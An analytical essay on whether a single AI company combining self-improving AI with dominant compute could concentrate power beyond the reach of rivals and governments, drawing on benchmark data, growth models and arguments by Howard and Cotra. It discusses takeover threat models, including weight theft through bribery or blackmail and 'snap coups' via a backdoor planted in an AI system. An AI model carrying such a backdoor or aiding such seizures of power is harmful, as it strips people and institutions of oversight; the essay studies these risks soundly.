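# Power concentration when one company controls self-improving AI and most of the computing power

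## Self-improving AI, computing power and who leads now

Power concentration means that a few people gain control over decisions that many people and institutions used to share or check. AI could cause this in a new way. Suppose one company has the best AI system in the world and uses it to design the next one. The new system is better at AI research, so the one after it arrives sooner, is a bigger improvement, or both. Suppose the company also owns most of the chips used for this research. Rivals would then have weaker AI systems doing their research and fewer chips to run them on, and the gap could widen until no competitor, and perhaps no government, could restrain the leader.

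People who take this scenario seriously disagree about whether a company could get that far and whether anyone would let it. Governments, foreign states, thieves and the company's own staff would all have reasons to take, copy or wreck the technology first. Whether they succeeded would depend heavily on what the company owns and how close behind its competitors are.

### What goes into a frontier model

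A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. At the end of 2026, the frontier models are the best of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini models, with several Chinese companies close behind. Each model is a neural network, a mathematical function containing billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the outputs are useful.

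Training an AI model takes data and a great deal of compute, the computing power that companies use to train models, run them and test research ideas. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), divides training into two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, and researchers track its "loss", a measure of how badly it predicts. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as science problems and programming jobs, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this helps to explain why models have improved so much at mathematics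 and code in particular.

Algorithmic progress means finding methods that get more capability from the same compute, and it can matter as much as buying chips. In December 2026 the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including ones that set new records, each took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, often far fewer. McCandlish said people tend to overestimate the figure, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Chip counts are therefore an imperfect guide to who is ahead. But better methods and more compute are linked advantages, because researchers mostly find better methods by running experiments, which also need chips.

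The last ingredient is the research staff, and this is the one that AI might replace.

### Which of the work AI can do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the staff's work into engineering (writing code, setting up the machinery, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). AI has already taken over much of the engineering. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. That share measures who wrote the code and is little evidence of who had the ideas.

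Claude can also carry out research once somebody has posed the question. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, a group of Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. However, humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

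The models are weaker at choosing research steps well. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the suggestions of the best model of April 2026 to the humans' choices 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. On a separate set of 127 moments when the human had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The 20% figure is a better guide to whether a company could do without its researchers.

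Tests run outside the companies gave similar but less favourable results. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. Salvaggio describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers and had the papers' human researchers grade the results. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at choosing hypotheses, using feedback and recognising that an approach had failed and they should start again.

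### From assistance to recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems design and build better AI systems, which then do the same, with little human work. Some AI companies use the term more loosely, for any contribution that AI makes to improving models, while others reserve it for a fully autonomous process, according to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). Under the loose definition, it began years ago, when programmers first used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. The scenario of a runaway leader requires self-improvement in the strict sense.

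By that definition, self-improvement has not begun. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while people still supervised it. Some insiders expect the rest to happen quickly. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that a model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. Clark is not a disinterested forecaster, because his employer sells the technology, but his forecast is specific enough to check.

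An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI capability caused by recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. In a passage that Salvaggio quotes, Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

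The difference between assisted research and the full loop is larger than it may look because the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole, a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law. If a tenth of the work still goes at human pace, even infinitely fast AI on the rest makes the whole at most ten times faster. Anthropic has already run into this limit: once Claude was producing code in bulk, the human reviewers became the bottleneck. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has estimated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research so far, but any such estimate applies to a process that still includes people.

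If people were removed from the loop, they would no longer limit the pace of AI research. According to Anthropic, the pace would then depend on compute and on how fast the AI systems find more efficient methods. A company with twice the chips could run twice as many AI researchers. Today a smaller company can make up for having fewer chips by hiring better people, but in a closed loop it would have to make up the difference some other way. This is why the scenario pairs self-improving AI with a dominant compute advantage, in which one company controls so much compute that no rival can match its training runs or research experiments.

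### Why weights can be copied and data centres cannot

A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called its weights. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 3 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers). At one or two bytes per parameter, the file is three to six terabytes and fits on a single consumer hard drive, so its size would not stop a thief. Anyone who copies it can run the model with enough compute, without repeating any of the training, and the original owner still has the file.

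A data centre consists of chips, buildings, cooling and a supply of electricity, and anyone who wants a second one has to buy and build all of it again. An attacker can seize or destroy a data centre but cannot copy it.

Moonshot itself showed that a company can have a popular model but too little computing power to serve it. It launched an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). The company still went ahead with plans to make K3 an open-weight model, which meant publishing its weights so that other organisations could run it on their own machines. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models private.

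Suppose a rival steals the weights of the leader's best model but has only a tenth of the leader's chips. At first both have an equally good AI researcher, but the leader can run ten copies for each one the rival runs. The leader then pulls ahead again if compute sets the pace of self-improvement, but if progress depends more on ideas, the theft may keep the rival level for a long time.

Ideas are fairly easy to copy because documents contain them and employees take them to new jobs. AI companies act as if they know this. When METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it was "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

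### The standings in December 2026

The most convenient yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one scale, so that models can still be compared after they max out individual tests. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days. The previous generation was about as close. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164, and found that OpenAI's model led in mathematics while Anthropic's led in software engineering.

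Other tests rank the models differently, so which company is ahead depends on the task. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) compared the November releases on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, though they thought it was bad at software engineering. The same model entered the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) in second place.

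Leads have also been short. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the longest, topping the Epoch index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI.

Open-weight models are also close behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On December 3, 2026, Fable 5.2 led the index Raschka used with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337, which Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. Epoch AI, using its own index,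 found an average lag of four months in early 2026.

A company's capability lead is how much more its best model can do than the next company's. The faster AI improves, the larger the capability lead for the same lag in months. Epoch AI calculates that the top score on the Epoch index rose almost twice as fast over the past two years as over the two before, so three months behind in 2026 is nearly as far behind as six months was in 2023. If self-improvement made progress much faster still, a rival could stay three months behind and have a far less capable model.

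These comparisons cover only released models, and the companies have better ones they haven't released. 机器之心 reported that Anthropic's December figures included three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The strongest scores 186.3 on Anthropic's own capability index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2. Lifland (2026) observed in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that this gap is about the size of the step between two recent Claude releases, so the model looks like a normal next step rather than a sudden jump ahead. OpenAI also has an unreleased model from November, and nobody outside the companies can say which of the two is better. Cotra and Denain (2026) showed in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, but OpenAI measured it on text from its own codebase,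 so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's curve.

On this evidence, no company yet holds the position the scenario describes. People still direct the research, the top two companies are roughly level, and several large firms share the world's AI chips. This judgement is least certain about private models. Anthropic published the results of its August model about four months later, in December. No model since GPT-4 has stayed at the top of the public index for that long, so a company could gain and lose a lead of that length before outsiders had the results to notice it.

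## The argument that one company's control would be unstable

No company has pulled far ahead yet, so nobody knows how governments, rivals and thieves would treat one that did. The idea that they would act against it goes back at least to 2023, when it came up in a dispute over licensing laws.

### Howard's case against licensing

In mid-2023 a group of researchers, many of them connected to OpenAI or Google, proposed safety standards for developing the most powerful AI models and suggested that developers might need a licence before starting. The European Parliament wanted similar rules in the EU's AI Act. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard (2023) argued that both plans could make people less safe, because they would give too much power to the few companies allowed to build such models. Howard co-founded fast.ai, a group that teaches people to program AI, and has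 long favoured publishing models openly.

Nobody can build a computer that its owner can't misuse, and he thought the same was true of a general-purpose model, which can attempt nearly any task. He concluded that the only way to prevent misuse is to keep the model itself away from people and let them use it only through a narrow service, as the public used GPT-4 through ChatGPT. But the company's staff still have the whole model. They can retrain it on new data, study its internal workings, change its weights and use it without the restrictions that everyone else faces.

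This advantage would grow, because better AI helps to build better AI. People with the full model, Howard wrote, "can build new models faster and better than those without". His examples were modest by the standards of 2026. Google had used AI to design neural networks and improve their training, and researchers were already training some models on the outputs of others. He also described an ordinary commercial loop, in which better products attract more users, whose data improve the products further.

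Howard concluded that if AI became enormously powerful, "this huge power differential is unsustainable". Anyone who cared about power or money would need full access, since nobody without it could compete. He expected some people to use bribery, blackmail or trickery to copy the weights, and others to train their own models. GPT-4 may have cost about $100 million, which he thought even the smallest of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford. People who could do neither would try to rise to the top of the companies that held the models or the government departments that regulated them.

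Paying to join now looks the least plausible option. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports a startup founder saying in 2025 that AI labs needed to raise another $20 billion every year. Theft and infiltration still look plausible, but they support a narrower conclusion than Howard's. His list of likely "haves", which includes big companies, governments, organised crime and anyone whose friends pass them a copy, shows that a company would struggle to keep its model to itself, but not that the gap between people with the model and people without it would ever close. Howard himself had doubts. He thought history suggested that only violence undoes such gaps, but added that, against AI surveillance, perhaps "even violence will be an ineffective solution".

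Howard did not predict that AI would become this powerful. He cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%, and he wanted governments to take their time and regulate risky uses of AI instead of its development. That forecast is hard to defend now, but his warning about power did not depend on it. In a June 2026 thread that the programmer Willison (2026) reposted on his blog, Howard was still warning of a "dangerous power imbalance", because the top lab was using its best model for its own research. He thought a lab that wanted to slow AI down should stop doing this.

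### Cotra's version

Ajeya Cotra (2026), who forecasts AI progress, argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that a dominant company could emerge without the licensing laws that Howard expected to create such companies. Her reason is that the same lead in months is a larger lead in capability when AI improves faster. She thinks there is a good chance that a company slightly ahead when AI first matches human researchers would soon have systems vastly more powerful than its competitors'. Human institutions and everyone else's AI might then be unable to defend against those systems, which would leave no one outside the company able to check its power.

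Cotra objects to this on principle ("Private companies should not have the power of nation states") and suggests rules to prevent it, but she does not predict that anybody would seize the company. A reader commenting as Linch thought partial or full nationalisation was much more likely, with the executive branch controlling model releases and the values that the models learn. Linch did not find this reassuring, because a government in that position would also hold concentrated power.

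Neither Cotra nor Howard sets out the whole argument. Cotra explains how a company could come to dominate, and Howard explains why others would not accept it.

### The five premises

Put together and made explicit, it runs as follows:

1. AI that can do AI research enlarges its owner's lead.
2. The leader has so much more compute than its rivals that they cannot follow, even if they learn its methods.
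3. The lead eventually becomes power over states.
4. Other people foresee this and have the means to intervene.
5. The leader cannot convince them that it will not use its power against them.

The conclusion is that others will contest the company's dominance before it is secure. They may contest it and lose.

The first and third premises are close to what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will pull away from everyone else and then be able to disarm them with little loss. They usually have countries in mind, but in a scenario by Rose Hadshar, published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the executives of a single AI company come to dominate the United States and eventually the world. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden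 and Hadshar, 2025) likewise says that the leading project could gain a huge advantage once AI surpasses human experts at AI research.

Anthropic once used a commercial version of this idea to raise money. In a pitch to investors quoted by Amadori and colleagues, it predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". At the end of 2026, OpenAI is about level with Anthropic. The prediction was about later models, so it could still come true, but no single company has the lead it would require.

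The argument has a separate premise about compute because rivals can learn the leader's methods. If they could also run those methods on just as many chips, the leader would keep losing its lead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats data and compute as self-reinforcing advantages, and counts only five companies in control of the models on which most other AI products depend. It treats this as the corporate form of power concentration, alongside state surveillance.

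The third premise has prominent critics. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. Other writers they cite think espionage would make any lead short-lived. If those writers are right, rivals would catch up by spying on the leader, and nobody would have to attack it to end its dominance.

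The fourth premise is why some people who take extreme power concentration seriously worry less about companies. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous nonplus (2026), estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers intend. Routes led by the head of an AI company account for only about 8 of those 23 percentage points, mainly because the company's home government could notice the danger and step in. Nonplus admits that the numbers are mostly gut estimates, but the reason is a good one. Foreign governments have cruder means, such as military action, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for chips that could enforce agreements about AI, lists among the things rival states might do to pre-empt a runaway leader.

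A government with the means to act must also know that it needs to. Field and colleagues asked researchers what companies would do with models good enough to speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep such models internal and only a fifth expected a public release. The researchers mostly meant that the public would not get the models, so a government might still know about them, but a foreign rival would probably have to rely on spies to find out.

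The fifth premise concerns what political scientists call a commitment problem. A company can promise to behave well, but nobody could enforce the promise once the company had become too strong. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), the worst fear that an American lead could cause abroad is of "trampling", in which the United States uses its lead to threaten other countries' survival. A company's promise would do little to ease that fear, since the American government might take over the company. Even an agreement that solved the other dangers of AI could leave this one in place, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). Against the premise, Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might itself help countries make binding commitments. If it did so early enough, the fifth premise would fail and the two sides could strike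 a bargain.

### How the premises depend on each other

The argument requires self-improvement to be fast enough that others fear the leader, but slow enough that they have time to respond. If the leader went from slightly ahead to unbeatable in three weeks, a court case would take far too long, as would most military planning. If it took three years, governments would have plenty of time, but rivals would also have time to catch up through ordinary competition. The argument works best somewhere in between, and strengthening the first premise makes the fourth harder to defend.

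The argument can avoid this problem if people act on what they expect, before the leader has any unusual power. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that the mere perception that an adversary is months from a breakthrough could upset relations between states, because rivals will act on rumours. So the leader could come under attack even if the first three premises were false, provided enough powerful people believed them.

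Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that attacks, or just the fear of them, could stop advanced developers from rushing ahead and so make a big lead harder to reach. In that case the argument would be right, but there would be little visible evidence for it, because no company would get far enough ahead to provoke an attack. They make this claim cautiously, because AI might improve cyber defence more than cyberattacks, and nobody knows how far states would go to hold back an opponent.

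### What "unstable equilibrium" means

A situation is an equilibrium if nothing in it tends to change it. When the situation depends on people's choices, game theorists use a test from the mathematician John Nash. It is an equilibrium if nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. An equilibrium is stable if the effects of any small disturbance die away, and unstable if they grow.

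A ball at the bottom of a bowl is in a stable equilibrium, because it rolls back after a nudge. A ball balanced on top of an upturned bowl is in an unstable equilibrium, because it stays there until something nudges it and then rolls all the way off. A ball on the side of the upturned bowl is not in equilibrium, because it starts rolling without a nudge.

A company might dominate its rivals but still be vulnerable to a determined government. If that government would gain by taking over the company while everyone else carried on as before, it already has a reason to act, without any accident or provocation. Strictly speaking, the company's dominance is then no equilibrium at all, rather than an unstable one, because in a Nash equilibrium no party can gain by changing only its own actions.

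The five premises do not quite prove this. If they are true, other people have a motive and the means to intervene, but they may still do nothing if intervening would bring them too much harm. A government could believe that an American company was about to become unbeatable, have missiles that could reach its data centres, and still prefer the risk of leaving the company alone to the risk of nuclear war. The company's dominance is unstable only if at least one party that is able to intervene expects to be better off doing so. This is the most important gap in the argument, and it has to be filled separately for each party that might intervene, because a home government risks far less by using a court order than a foreign government would by launching a missile strike.

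Where the costs are high, dominance might instead be an unstable equilibrium in the exact sense. Suppose two governments would both rather wait, but neither would accept the other getting the company's models first. As long as both wait, neither gains by moving alone. But if one hears a rumour that the other is preparing to move, it prepares too. The other government notices and starts preparing, which makes the rumour true. Such mistakes are easier to make with AI than with older weapons because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise. They add that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

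The two cases call for different ways of keeping the peace. Hotlines, inspections and better information help in the case of the two nervous governments because they stop small disturbances from growing. They won't restrain a government that has correctly concluded it would gain by attacking. Deterring that government would require changing what it stands to gain or lose.

Once the leader is too strong for anyone to hurt, by contrast, an attack brings only punishment. Nobody gains by trying, so secure dominance passes Nash's test easily. It may even be extremely stable. The OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, quoted in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, has warned that AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships". Amadori and colleagues are less sure that a winner would be safe from its own people. They raise the possibility of "snap coups", in which somebody who controls the AI, perhaps through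 a hidden backdoor planted by an engineer, suddenly overturns the chain of command. Such a coup would change who was in charge but leave power as concentrated as before.

### Equality between companies would be unstable too

If the first premise is true, competition can't be relied on to keep the companies level. Let *g* be the gap in capability between two companies, and suppose that each round of self-improvement multiplies it by a factor *r*. After *n* rounds the gap is *g* × *r*ⁿ. A gap of exactly zero stays at zero, so equality is an equilibrium, but if *r* is greater than 1, any other gap grows. The equilibrium is then unstable, like the ball on top of the bowl. With *r* at 1.5, a lead of one point becomes 2.25 points after two rounds and about 7.6 after five. A lucky experiment or an early delivery of chips would be enough to start such a lead.

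If *r* is below 1, gaps shrink and equality is stable. This could happen because ideas leak quickly or because catching up is easier than pushing ahead. The short leads of recent years look more like this case, but people did most of the research that produced them, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if AI did the research.

If *r* did rise above 1, the market would tend towards monopoly. Howard's loop of products, users and data would strengthen that tendency, and a company with better AI could earn more money to spend on more chips. But as the gap widened, governments and rivals would have more reason to respond. Neither equality nor dominance would then be stable, and the outcome would depend heavily on whether the gap grew faster than governments could act.

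The leading companies are currently far from that kind of dominance, at least in money. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. These figures could be falsely reassuring, because a company that kept its best AI for its own research might become very powerful before its income grew to match.

Political intervention would not necessarily bring competition back either. A government that broke the leader up, or made it share its models, would narrow the gap. If the government instead nationalised the company and kept it running, the state would own the monopoly. This is one reason people who worry about power concentration disagree about whom to fear. According to *New 80k problem profile*, some mainly fear the head of an AI lab and others a head of state. In nonplus's estimate, most of the risk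 involves a head of government.

### Unstable, unjust or dangerous

In his essay, Howard makes three claims that critics of concentrated AI power often make together. He says the gap in power could not last. He also says it would divide the world into "haves" and "have-nots", and that the have-nots would contribute little of value because they could use AI only through narrow portals. Finally, he says a fight for power could itself trigger the misuse of AI that destroys society.

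The claims are easy to confuse because people who believe one usually believe the others, but each could be true without the rest. A dictatorship that lasted forever would be unjust but stable. If a court broke up a dominant company in an orderly way, the company's dominance would have proved unstable without endangering anyone. A leading company that nobody dared to challenge might still build an AI system it could not control.

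The claim that dominance is unstable and the claim that it is unjust also need different kinds of support. Whether dominance is unstable depends on what governments, thieves and employees would do. Whether it is unjust is a moral question, and Cotra's line about private companies and nation states would be just as good an answer however long the company stayed dominant. The danger depends partly on how people fight over the leader's position and partly on what the leader does with it. The prediction that dominance would not last should therefore alarm a reader who mainly fears war, even though it may comfort one who mainly fears tyranny.

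In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers about AI that automates AI research. Eleven of them were current or former employees of the leading AI companies. Power concentration came up as a concern in 6 of the 25 interviews, while 18 included the worry that such AI would make every other AI risk worse, and 17 the worry that society would not adapt in time. The paper's abstract lists power concentration among the most frequent concerns, which overstates how often it came up.

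The count of six is also rough. The interviewers asked an open question about risks, so the count includes only people who raised the subject themselves, and others might have agreed if asked directly. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, ten of whom came through personal contacts or recommendations, and a single researcher sorted the answers into themes.

One of the six researchers who worried about concentrated power clearly thought that it would be stable. This researcher, who used to work at a leading AI company, feared a "winner-take-all" contest in which the first to automate AI research would permanently control the future of AI development. Other researchers expressed views closer to Howard's when the interviewers asked whether companies would keep their best models to themselves. Researchers in seven interviews suggested that governments might step in to prevent it, and one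 of them, who worked at a leading company, expected that "the FBI would raid them". In three interviews, researchers doubted that a company could keep its advantage, because employees change jobs, spies steal secrets and other people make the same discoveries.

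## Whether self-improvement turns a small lead into a large one

Suppose two companies have been improving their models at the same pace for years, with one three months ahead. The leader then finishes a model that makes its research ten times faster. The rival needs another three months at the old pace to build an equally good model. In that time, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in 30 months.

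Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the top score on its capabilities index had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a three-month lead equals 3.5 points. If progress were twice as fast, the same lead would equal 7 points, and if it were ten times as fast, 35. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

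The example assumes that the speed-up arrives all at once, stays at exactly tenfold and needs no chips that the leader doesn't already have. It assumes that an index point is worth the same at every level, which nobody has shown, and that the rival learns nothing from the leader. It also assumes that the rival gets no help from its own, slightly weaker models, which is already false for the top two companies. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports that the tenth of OpenAI researchers who use AI most went from about $1,000 of coding-agent use a day at the start of summer 2026 to over $7,000 by the end of August.

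The rival in the example is still three months behind, and it can also speed up tenfold once it has its own research model. The gap then stays at 35 points for as long as both companies keep up that pace. If the leader returns to the old pace and the rival does the same three months later, the gap shrinks back to 3.5 points. A single speedup therefore gives the leader a large advantage for a while, but the advantage keeps growing only if the leader's pace keeps rising.

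### Whether the acceleration can feed itself

Economists who study innovation have a standard way to ask this. Let *A* stand for algorithmic efficiency, so that *A* doubles when a new method reaches the same capability with half the training compute. Cunningham and colleagues borrow a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, in which the speed of improvement depends on research effort, *E*, and on how good the methods already are:

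d*A*/d*t* ∝ *E*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

The exponent λ measures the returns to effort. Doubling the effort multiplies progress by 2^λ, which is usually less than two because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, *E*^λ × *A*^(−β). If effort stays the same and β is above zero, growth slows as the easy ideas run out.

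Human researchers don't multiply when algorithms improve, but AI researchers do. If better methods also make models cheaper to run, a company with a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many copies each time *A* doubles. Research effort is then proportional to *A*, and the growth rate becomes:

(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* ∝ *A*^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. For illustration, if λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.3, making it 23% faster. With the two values swapped, each doubling makes growth 19% slower, even though AI is doing all the research. Machines that design machines might therefore produce better ones at an ever slower rate, which undermines I. J. Good's argument that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

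*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up even while each improvement takes more work, if enough extra effort goes in. Human industries have managed this by hiring more people, and an AI company can do it by buying more chips. But then the acceleration lasts only as long as the company keeps buying more.

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it needs no extra people or compute. They tried to estimate whether AI has reached that point, using a slightly longer chain of causes in which better algorithms make models more capable and more capable models add to research effort. They estimated the ratio λ/β from historical growth rates. During steady growth, it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assumed both triple every year, so the ratio is 1. From Epoch AI's data, they estimated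 that each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the capabilities index. On those figures, the loop sustains itself if each extra index point raises research effort by at least 15%.

Nobody has measured that last number properly, so they used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. That comes to about 9% a point over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave almost no benefit, and Claude Opus 4.8. They think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, so the true figure should be lower still. They also think the return per point is rising.

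Their result depends heavily on the inputs. Their table of evidence includes a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted. Using tenfold instead of threefold, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7% a point, which is less than the 9% they estimated. Research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold recently, which would push the threshold back up. The calibration is useful for showing what the companies should measure, but it can't establish whether AI is above or below the threshold. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors called it "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

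### When experiments need chips

The simple model, in which more AI researchers always means more research, leaves out the compute that researchers need to test their ideas. If a company multiplies its researchers by a hundred but has the same chips for experiments, the researchers may spend most of their time waiting to use them.

How much a shortage of chips limits research depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between thinking and experiments. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, so careful thought, cleverer designs and small trial runs can make up for the shortage. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and more of one is little use without more of the other. If both inputs count equally and the supply of chips is fixed, an infinite supply of researchers would only double the total research effort when σ is 0.5. When σ is 1, ten times the researchers would give about 3.2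 times the effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* what each case implies if AI can fully replace human researchers while the number of chips stays fixed. In the notation above, with γ for the weight of compute in research:

| Thinking and experiments | Growth explodes only if |
|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | λ is greater than β |
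| In between (σ equal to 1) | (1 − γ)λ is greater than β |
| Complements (σ below 1) | β is below zero, so ideas get easier to find |

They find the last condition fairly implausible, with good reason. If ideas got easier to find as research went on, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent their money between 2014 and 2024, when compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. A strong shift in spending towards compute would suggest that compute and researchers are good substitutes. From 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimated σ at 2.58, a value at which a software-driven explosion is possible.

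The paper then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, because frontier models had been growing and a realistic experiment needed more compute each year. This one change gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on which measure is used.

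The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed, both estimates could be off, the second one badly.

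Companies need chips for large training runs as well as for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues showing that methods have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones, about 2.5-fold a year against 1.5-fold. Some of the best new methods may therefore be of little use to a company that doesn't have enough chips for a bigger run. A shortage of compute would limit how fast a leading company could accelerate, but it would limit a rival with fewer chips even more.

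### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence so far on how much AI has sped up AI research comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

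The main published measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would hardly count as an acceleration. An earlier estimate, in the documentation for a Claude Haiku model, was about 1.7, and newer, unreleased internal models raised it to 1.9, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

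When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the acceleration never happened. Either way, the estimate compares Anthropic with its own past. OpenAI was still roughly level with Anthropic in November, after a year in which Anthropic's pace had supposedly doubled, so the speed-up had not yet produced a lead.

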